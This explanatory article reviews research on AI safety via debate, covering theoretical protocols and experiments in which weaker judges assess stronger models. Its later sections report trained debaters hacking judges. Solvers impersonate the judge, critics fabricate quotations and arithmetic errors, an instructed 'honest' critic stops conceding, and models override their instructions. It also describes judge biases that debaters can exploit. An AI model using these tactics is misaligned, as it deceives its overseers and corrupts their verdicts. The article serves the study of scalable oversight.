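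The guarantee for Bob holds only on average over a set of questions, so a dishonest Alice may still win on some of them. It also requires Bob to adapt to Alice, because the proof builds his probabilities by repeatedly playing Alice's strategy against itself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors.

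### Choosing a sub-claim by lot

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* removes both weaknesses. Instead of estimating probabilities, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses immediately, or pursues one of her sub-claims, chosen at random.

To measure sensitivity, Bob gives every sub-claim a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more. In any set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion, the weights must add up to at least 1. The smallest total weight that satisfies this is the argument's sensitivity, ρ. Bob then picks sub-claim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she is wrong about must form such a set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

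| Alice's argument | Fewest false sub-claims that would overturn it | Sensitivity ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| None of 100 ranges contains a divisor | 1 | 100 | At least 1% |

The developer sets a limit on ρ. With a limit of 4, Alice could make the argument about 66 papers but would lose if she tried either of the others. If the debate goes down *d* levels, Bob catches a dishonest Alice with a probability of at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With the same limit and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so 293 runs would catch her at least once with 99% probability. By comparison, a three-level tree with 99 branches at each level has 970,299 claims at the bottom to check.

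Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such a tree if it can access human judgment only by asking questions. A designer would need some insight into how the judge reaches her answers to get past this limit.

The improvement removes most of the rivalry. The original hope was that a rival would use his knowledge to find the flaw. Here Bob needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument, but he doesn't need to know whether any sub-claim is true. An ordinary program could calculate the weights and use them to pick a sub-claim at random. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could take debate any further.

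### How much does the judge have to read?

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's workload by a question's *debate query complexity*, defined as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read to decide a debate about the question correctly.

They keep this number low through cross-examination. Any computation can be broken into gates, elementary steps that each turn two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob writes down the position of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then that gate's output and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* gates, this takes at most

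log₂ *s* + 3

bits. A thousand gates require about 13 bits, a million about 23 and a trillion about 43. Doubling the size of the computation adds a single bit to what the judge reads.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply the same trick to the judge's own work by having Alice write out the judge's reasoning and Bob point to a mistake in it. They use this to show that any question an efficient debate can settle can be settled with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length *n*, every protocol needs at least log₂ *n* bits.

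Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read around 20 bits, however hard the question. But 20 is the theoretical minimum for an input of that length. By their formula, if the judge's reasoning took a trillion gates to write out, she would need to read up to 43 bits. Both numbers are tiny, although one bit might take a person an hour to verify and another only a glance. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address obfuscated arguments. They list as an open problem whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters' computing power were limited.

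### When the judge has blind spots

If a verdict depends on a few small checks, a mistake in one of them can decide the debate. The theorems don't account for such mistakes. The 2025 and 2026 protocols that consult a human treat her as an oracle, meaning a source that answers any question, and assume that her answers to the final questions are correct. Their proofs show that a debate will reach the conclusion that follows from her judgments, which is true only if those judgments are right.

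Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime, a common mistake because 91 = 7 × 13 doesn't look divisible. There are 31 primes from 1 to 128, but Alice claims there are 32 and always puts the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Bob sees what she is doing, but he has to challenge that half every time because all her other numbers are right. After seven rounds, the judge looks at 91 and rules for Alice. She wins because the judge is wrong about one number out of 128, and Bob's skill only brings the debate to that number faster.

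The general argument is in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), which shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a judge should be measured by how she does on the worst claims a dishonest debater could steer the debate towards, rather than by her average accuracy.

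Real judges make errors that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added jargon, padding, fallacies or misleading first impressions to one side of a debate about a detective story. People's verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

Limiting an argument's sensitivity to errors in its sub-claims offers some protection. In the argument about 66 papers, Alice would need at least 17 false sub-claims that survive scrutiny. If each of those rests on a similar argument, and so on for three levels, she would need 17³, or 4,913, final claims that the judge gets wrong in her favour. Scattered mistakes are unlikely to favour her that often, but a consistent bias might, for example if the judge trusts any paper written in confident technical language.

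But repeating the debate also gives the judge more chances to rule against an honest Alice by mistake. If the judge errs at random on 1% of final claims, she has a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 runs. The developer therefore couldn't treat a single loss as proof of lying, and would have to compare Alice's loss rate with the judge's error rate, which would take more runs.

### Would a jury help?

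Voudouris and co-authors suggest replacing the single judge with a jury whose members have different weaknesses, which might make it harder for a dishonest debater to win. Suppose a judge gets 1% of possible final claims wrong, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 200 claims. If the errors are independent across claims, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will fool the judge. Now take three jurors who each get 1% of claims wrong, independently of one another. Their majority is wrong on only 0.03% of claims, and the debater's chance of finding a claim that fools the majority falls to about 6%.

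A debater with more claims to choose from can make up for this. With about 6,700 claims, the chance of finding a blind spot is back to 87%. A jury therefore makes the search longer, but the debater can still succeed.

Shared biases are harder to overcome. If 0.3% of claims fool all three jurors, the debater has at least a 45% chance of finding one among 200, and adding more jurors with the same bias won't lower that chance. Voudouris and co-authors predicted this problem, according to Carro and colleagues, whose own tests found that larger panels of copies of one model did no better. Choosing jurors from different AI companies may not be enough, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that juries of models from different families were still less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

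Voudouris and co-authors also leave several practical questions open, including how much weight to give a confident juror, whether jurors should discuss a case before voting, and whether people and models should serve on the same jury. Discussion could spread a good objection but also make jurors' errors less independent.

Another approach is to redesign the protocol to tolerate some mistakes by the judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, the UK AI Security Institute models the judge as wrong on a small share of questions, without anyone knowing which ones, and acknowledges that this is an assumption. The assumption becomes less plausible if the debaters train on the judge's verdicts, since they may then learn to steer the debate towards those questions.

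## Does debate help a weaker judge in practice?

The proofs about debate assume that the debaters play well and that the judge gets the final questions right. To test debate without those assumptions, researchers have had existing language models argue about questions with known answers, then counted how often a weaker judge picks the right answer. They don't train the debaters for these experiments, so the debaters have no chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses.

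How good debate looks depends on what it is compared with. Being right 70% of the time after a debate is a poor result if the judge would have been right 75% of the time alone. Researchers also compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, to see whether adding an opponent helps. Giving the judge an answer and one independent critique of it shows whether the rest of the debate matters.

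Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). If people can't tell true answers from false ones, that training teaches a model to sound right, so the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy.

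A model in everyday use chooses its own answer. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and the judge believes whatever it says. She will be right 80% of the time if the model picks its side, but only 50% if the experimenter assigns the side by tossing a coin. Debate can beat this assigned consultancy and still do worse than trusting the model. *Open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers, is therefore a harder baseline for debate to beat.

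### Early experiments hid the text from the judge

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people questions about passages they hadn't read in full. Each person saw one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, both by writers who knew the passage. The arguments didn't help people answer correctly. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

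Michael and colleagues got a better result with experienced debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters could show the judge short, verified quotations from a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

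Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the stories from the judge, but made the models more persuasive by having them draft each argument 16 times and using the most convincing draft.

| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

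More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This is consistent with the idea that having an opponent makes persuasive skill useful to the judge. But the judges didn't have the text, so debate may have helped mainly by showing them the right quotations.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate helps a weaker judge on nine tasks. In some of them, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy on every task. They were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but debate gave little or no advantage over judging alone when nothing was hidden.

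The researchers also let the models choose sides. A lone consultant convinced the judge as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When the consultant faced an opponent, the judge accepted slightly fewer right answers and rejected many more wrong ones. The researchers suspect their model judges had plenty of practice at answering questions but little at judging arguments.

### When a critic helps a model judge

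Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps if nothing is hidden. They used 976 programming problems, where a right answer passes hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, a model sees examples of how one grid turns into another and must produce the exact output for a new grid.

One copy of a stronger model, the proposer, writes an answer. Another copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees with it, and both then give two rounds of speeches. A weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the proposer defends the same answer without a critic.

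Most of the answers were right, so a judge that approved everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored right and wrong answers separately and averaged the two scores, a measure called macro-F1. The score for each kind of answer is

2*c*/(2*c* + *m*),

where *c* is how many answers of that kind the judge identified and *m* is how many mistakes it made. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves them all scores 150/175, or 0.86, on right answers and 0 on wrong ones. Its macro-F1 is 0.43, although it is correct 75% of the time.

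The table shows how much debate added to macro-F1, in hundredths, for each pairing of debater and judge. The last column shows how often the judge did some checking of its own in a sample of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over consultancy | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
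| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three pairings. The differences in the last two rows could be chance, though debate could have produced gains of up to about 0.03 to 0.05 that the experiment didn't detect.

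Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held for the three pairings where debate helped and failed for the other two. In every pairing, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that difference alone doesn't predict whether debate will help.

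In one of the programming problems, a critic helped the judge catch a faulty program. The task is to build a tree of *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so three points need at least 5, but the proposer's program also accepted totals of 3 and 4. Without a critic, the judge ran the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge built its own test and rejected it.

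The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem and dismissed a valid criticism. The critic correctly warned that the program would fail when the input was 0. The judge replied that the program handled 0 as a special case, although the program contained no such code, and approved it with 99% confidence.

In the successful pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing wrong approvals. The Gemini judge approved a wrong answer in 18.3% of all cases under consultancy, where it heard only the proposer, and in 8.3% under debate. Consultancy had made this judge more likely to approve any answer, right or wrong. When it saw the answer with no defence, it wrongly approved 13.3% of cases and wrongly rejected 10.8%. Adding the proposer's explanation cut wrong rejections to 0.8% but raised wrong approvals to 18.3%.

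Critics sometimes invented faults too, in 3–11% of programming cases but under 2% of logic puzzles. A false account of what a program does can sound convincing to a judge that doesn't run it. One critic left out a line that updates a counter, concluded that correct code would fail, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out.

### One critique was enough

The three successful judges showed no measurable difference in accuracy between reading only the critic's opening assessment and reading the full debate, and they reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. For Gemini, a full debate cost about $0.49 per puzzle, compared with $0.13 for a single critique. Elasky and colleagues limit this conclusion to judging finished answers, since rebuttals might still be useful in training.

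Adding a second consultant did not have the same benefit as adding a critic. When two consultants each wrote and defended an answer, the larger Qwen judge did no better than with one consultant, and the smaller one did worse.

Debate helped less when the judge was better. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the score under consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the score under debate stayed at about 0.83, so the gain from debate shrank from 0.14 to about 0.03. The original instructions had also lowered the score under consultancy by telling the judge to distrust the proposer's defence. With simpler instructions, the smaller judge gained about 0.07 from debate, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure.

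After reading the critic's output, the successful judges had accuracy within 0.03 of the critic's. A developer could therefore have used the critic's verdict instead of the judge's. The judge becomes necessary when the critic might mislead on purpose, which this experiment didn't test. Under the instructions for the programming tasks, the critic would lose if it disputed an answer the judge found correct, and both sides could win. This setup is more like an inspection than a contest between opposed advocates.

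A faulty answer key can also make debate look harmful. In an earlier experiment by the same group, judges seemed to approve 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to the benchmark and found faults in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task was to produce a series of dates from a range that included both ends, but its test accepted only a series with one date too few. Both debaters wrote correct code and the judge approved it, but the benchmark counted the approval as a mistake.

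### A test before deployment

Elasky and colleagues propose testing a debate system on a small set of tasks with known answers before using it. The developer measures how well the critic separates right answers from wrong ones and how well the judge does so when it sees only the answer, and looks at whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Under their proposal, the developer should use debate only if the critic has an advantage over the judge and the judge can make use of it.

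She could make the second part stricter by planting false objections to correct answers. A judge that defers to the critic would reject those answers, while one that checks the objections would mostly keep them. Elasky and colleagues instead used Claude Opus to label how judges had reasoned, and no person checked a sample of its labels.

Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either matters without the other. The gpt-oss judge might have checked more if its critic's arguments had been more useful.

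### Debate corrected people more often than it misled them

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models. They recruited about 690 participants online and analysed answers from 507 of them, split across five arrangements, two with group discussion. The questions covered 100 points about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. About half the participants held a false belief about the general topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read three rounds of argument and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in debates and served as the consultant.

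| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The gain from debate was statistically significant. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had similarly found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debates than after consultancies. Among those with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

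The debate group started with an unusually low score, so its gain of 16 percentage points is probably too high as a general estimate. Another 232 people read debates alone before discussing them. In all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. People who began with a false general belief gained most in the original debate group, where their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still below half.

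The design may also have made the lies easier to spot, because Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with a general claim. For example, a debater arguing that the United States had only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s also had to claim that reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist. Its opponent could rebut that by mentioning Concorde. A debater free to choose its lie might pick one that is harder to expose.

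### Model judges gave mixed results

The next table shows what happened when models judged the same kind of debates without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
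| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancy, which has no opponent, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so the opponent in debate was not obviously the cause of its decline there.

The order of the arguments strongly affected two of the small models. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 68% and 27%. A debater allowed to choose when to speak could easily win over these judges by going first.

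Because most of the models had already learned the facts, Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then improved the overall accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 7 and 10 percentage points, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had been given. These results are hard to interpret, since a judge that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions.

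### Voting worked better than discussion

Previous debate experiments had used one judge at a time. Carro and colleagues also took majority votes among groups of three people who had read the same debate. The members never met, because the researchers formed the groups afterwards from individual answers. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes counted in proportion to confidence. If three people are each right 59% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, so the groups did roughly as well as this calculation predicts.

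Discussing the debate did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In chat rooms of two to four participants, accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards, though their confidence rose. People who discussed the debate with two language models improved from 54.3% to 57.1%, but this gain could be due to chance.

Model juries were more likely to conform. In juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time during discussion, while judges in the majority did so 8% of the time. When the jury had to agree, the minority gave way 54% of the time, and the jury's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But the researchers counted the 4.1% of juries that never agreed as wrong, which could explain much of that fall.

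In juries of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Minority judges in these juries were more likely to change their answers if they held a false belief than if they held a true one. In juries of identical models, minority judges with true beliefs changed their answers more often. The mixed juries also had varied demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the different models alone.

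Confidence helped show which human verdicts to trust. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only about 28% of verdicts met that threshold. Among Claude judges with an assigned belief, confidence mostly depended on whether an answer fitted that belief, so those given a false belief were less confident when they were right.

### Why the two studies can both be right

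Elasky and colleagues found large gains for some model judges, while Carro and colleagues found few. The tasks differed in how much the judges could check. A judge can trace a program on a new input or compare a proposed rule with the example grids. But when judging a claim about 1970s aviation policy, it sees only the debaters' statements and has to rely on its memory and on how plausible those statements sound.

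The judges also differed in how much they had left to learn. Most of the larger models in Carro and colleagues' experiment started at around 85% or above, so the debaters could tell them little. Many of the human judges didn't know the answers, and a fact such as Concorde's years of passenger service could change their minds. Carro and colleagues give a similar explanation, and also suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are moderately stronger than a model judge. That would fit the poor results of Claude Sonnet 4 and the small models, since Sonnet 4 may be too close to its debaters in strength and the small models may be too weak to evaluate the arguments. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap in strength directly.

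The roles also differed between the two studies. Elasky and colleagues' critic could agree with a right answer, so the judge could learn something from whether it agreed. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend a falsehood, so the judge learned nothing from the fact that the debaters disagreed. Elasky and colleagues caution that their test of a critic's advantage doesn't apply directly to debates with assigned sides.

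A developer who replaces human judges with a model therefore can't assume that the model will benefit from debate as people do. She should first measure how well it judges alone, then with one critique, and swap the order of the arguments whenever both sides speak. If the critique doesn't help, these results suggest spending money on a better judge rather than on more rounds of debate, though for the most capable systems there may be no better model available.

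## What happens when debaters are trained to win?

Untrained debaters may mislead a judge by accident, but they have no way of learning what works. Training rewards them based on the judge's verdicts, so they can get more reward by exploiting any systematic error the judge makes.

Suppose a judge catches 95% of ordinary wrong solutions but accepts any solution that ends with a confident check of its own answer, even if the check is fake. If 2% of a model's wrong solutions contain a fake check, the judge accepts about 7% of all wrong solutions and looks reliable. Training reinforces the fake checks because they earn reward. Once 90% of wrong solutions contain one, the same judge accepts more than 90% of them.

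Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this without debate by training a small Qwen3 model on grade-school math with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of its answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. With reasoning allowed, the model was right 84% of the time at the start, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 percentage points because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

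After training, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter and neatly laid out, with arithmetic mistakes. They also fooled judges not used in training. One of these, a Gemma model, accepted 76% of the wrong answers written before training and 92% of those written after.

Human judges may have the same problem. Liu and colleagues prepared manipulated debates about detective stories and kept only those that moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. This selection is a crude version of what training does. The selected debates also shifted people's verdicts, though no single tactic had a statistically significant effect on its own.

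Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the earliest success with trained debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to defend assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but training consultants brought no such gain. However, most of debate's lead over ordinary consultancy disappeared when the judge read two consultants, one for each answer, who never saw each other's arguments. Hearing both sides seems to have mattered more than rebuttal. Because the debaters were assigned sides, the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

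### One model in both roles

The Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues does test this. One model, in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both Alice and Bob. Each round of training goes as follows.

1. Alice reads a competition-style math problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution for the judge.
2. Bob reads the problem and her solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique.
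3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes on Alice's final answer. Her share of the eight votes is her reward *r*, and Bob gets 1 − *r*.
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, using about half of each batch to improve its play as Alice and half to improve its play as Bob.

The judge never changes, and working alone it solves about 67% of the problems reserved for testing. The model being trained starts slightly below that level and soon passes it. This setup imitates a future in which developers use an older model to supervise a newer one's training.

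Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other arrangements. In one, the judge read Alice's solution with no critique. In the other, they rewarded her using the answer key, which gives a rough ceiling on what a judge could achieve. Otherwise, they used the key only for measurement.

After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first response. Kenton and colleagues explain in their commentary that Bob is there to make her reward more accurate. They would consider the debate to be working even if he lied, as long as Alice's solutions were correct. His lies matter if they lead the judge to wrong verdicts.

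### Measuring whether the judge can still tell right from wrong

A rising reward can mean that Alice is getting better at math or better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the answer key:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

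*TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and *FN* is the number it rejects. *TN* is the number of wrong answers it rejects, and *FP* is the number it accepts. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is correct, about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the answer key, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The researchers treat a fall in MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

The table works through an invented example with 100 solutions.

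| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Alice learns to fool the judge | 58 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Bob learns to fool the judge | 12 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Alice learns math | 70 of 84 | 4 of 16 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

When Alice fools the judge, her reward rises by half and the MCC falls by more than half, though she solves no more problems than before. The MCC also falls when Bob fools the judge into rejecting almost everything. A developer who watched only for rising rewards would miss this second case.

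In the last row, the MCC falls from 0.58 to 0.49 even though the judge's error rates are the same as before training. The judge still accepts five-sixths of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, but the MCC falls because wrong answers have become rarer. A small decline while accuracy is rising is therefore weak evidence of gaming, whereas a large decline while accuracy is falling is much harder to explain without gaming.

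### What debate changed

Without Bob, the MCC fell steadily as Alice learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such remarks by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, Alice didn't develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The MCC held steady for much longer, and her accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining.

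| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with the answer key would have gained 4.7 percentage points over the judge alone, and debate gained 2.1. With the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

This percentage is uncertain. The lower end of the researchers' 95% interval for debate is 73.7%, which would reduce the percentage to about 23% if the other two figures were exact. The interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The ceiling is also uncertain because it comes from a single training run.

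The levelling-off is more useful than the extra two points. A developer needs an answer key to find the peak and stop training there. Without one, she would probably train too long, which lowers accuracy a good deal with the judge alone but only a little with debate.

Debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable. Simpler remedies did worse than giving the judge no help. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, since the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made her accuracy fall faster afterward.

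Kenton and colleagues also found that learning to persuade a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning math does. When they trained on a fifth of the data, rewards from the answer key dropped sharply on unseen problems, while rewards from the judge dropped much less. Their explanation is that a mathematical skill helps with some problems, whereas the judge's weaknesses are much the same on all of them. A few exploitable tasks in a large training set might therefore teach the model a trick that it uses everywhere.

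### A weaker judge needs another round

To see what happens when the judge can't work out the answer, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They compared Alice alone, an ordinary debate between Alice and Bob, and a longer debate in which Alice also replies to Bob. The longer debate kept the judge's verdicts closest to the answer key, followed by the ordinary debate and then Alice alone. With the extra turn, Alice was nearly as accurate under this restricted judge as she was in an ordinary debate under the normal judge. The extra turn made no difference under the normal judge.

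This supports the idea that debate can make up for some weakness in a judge, but the transcripts are less encouraging. Facing the weakened judge, Bob made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Alice replied in bold type and capitals and attacked Bob in turn. The judge paid more attention to the math in these longer debates, and the researchers don't fully understand why.

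### Training overrides the players' instructions

In another set of runs, the researchers instructed Alice to give a wrong answer. At first she did, sometimes writing that she was supposed to get it wrong. During training, she learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a mistake. Her peak accuracy was close to that of a normally instructed Alice.

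Instructing Bob to be honest didn't help either. In most of the main runs, he was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker", put the truth first, and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a Bob instructed to present the strongest evidence against Alice. His reward was 1 − *r* in both cases, so admitting that Alice was right lost him votes.

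A developer cannot rely on a prompt to keep a critic honest when training rewards something else. The experiment is a mild test of misalignment, because a model that disregards an instruction to do badly may be quite different from one that has acquired its own reasons to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues leave the second case to future work.

When the researchers told both players to mislead the weakened judge, Bob invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted his claims. Alice's accuracy improved about as much as before, even though the judge's verdicts were worse.

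### Why the critic hacks the judge

Bob's incentives explain much of this behaviour. When Alice is right three times out of four, Bob can win votes in three-quarters of his debates only when the judge makes a mistake. He earns reward for finding real faults in the remaining quarter, but as Alice improves, more of his training consists of attacking correct work. He also moves second, so he can fit his critique to her solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique he makes.

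In the early runs, where Bob had no word limit and won almost every debate, Alice's accuracy collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, Alice earns about the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she can learn little from it. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by stating a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words in Bob's prompt and reducing his reward in proportion to any excess.

The word limit gives debaters less room to influence the judge, but it doesn't make them more honest or the judge more discerning. A firm's limits on who may speak to its decision makers work the same way. The word limit probably cuts off the most valuable critiques, because a quibble about wording fits in twenty words, but a subtle error in a long argument may take several paragraphs to explain to a judge that couldn't have found it.

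Bob could reason privately at any length, and the word limit applied only to his explanation of the faults he found. All three limits gave similar results on these problems, which suggests that 50 words were usually enough, perhaps because a mistake in competition math is often in a single line. Objections to the design of a large program would be harder to state so briefly. At 150 words Bob was already becoming more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, so the limit may not be able to go much higher with this judge.

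Even with the limit, Bob's criticism fell short of what the researchers had hoped for. He found steps that Alice had skipped, which the judge rightly took seriously, but he also quibbled over whether a problem meant real or complex numbers and insisted that her errors were catastrophic.

Part of the difficulty lies with the judge. In a separate test, the researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob according to the answer key. He learned to classify her solutions as right or wrong reasonably well. But when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too unlikely to change its initial judgment.

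### A similar experiment with a worse-behaved critic

In a concurrent experiment by another team, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, a Qwen3 model played both roles on easier math problems and a weaker model judged. The solutions became more accurate with training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic had learned to make harsh and unfounded objections. When the critic had two turns, it learned to approve the solution in the first and condemn it in the second, after the other side's last reply. A stronger judge slowed this down but didn't stop it.

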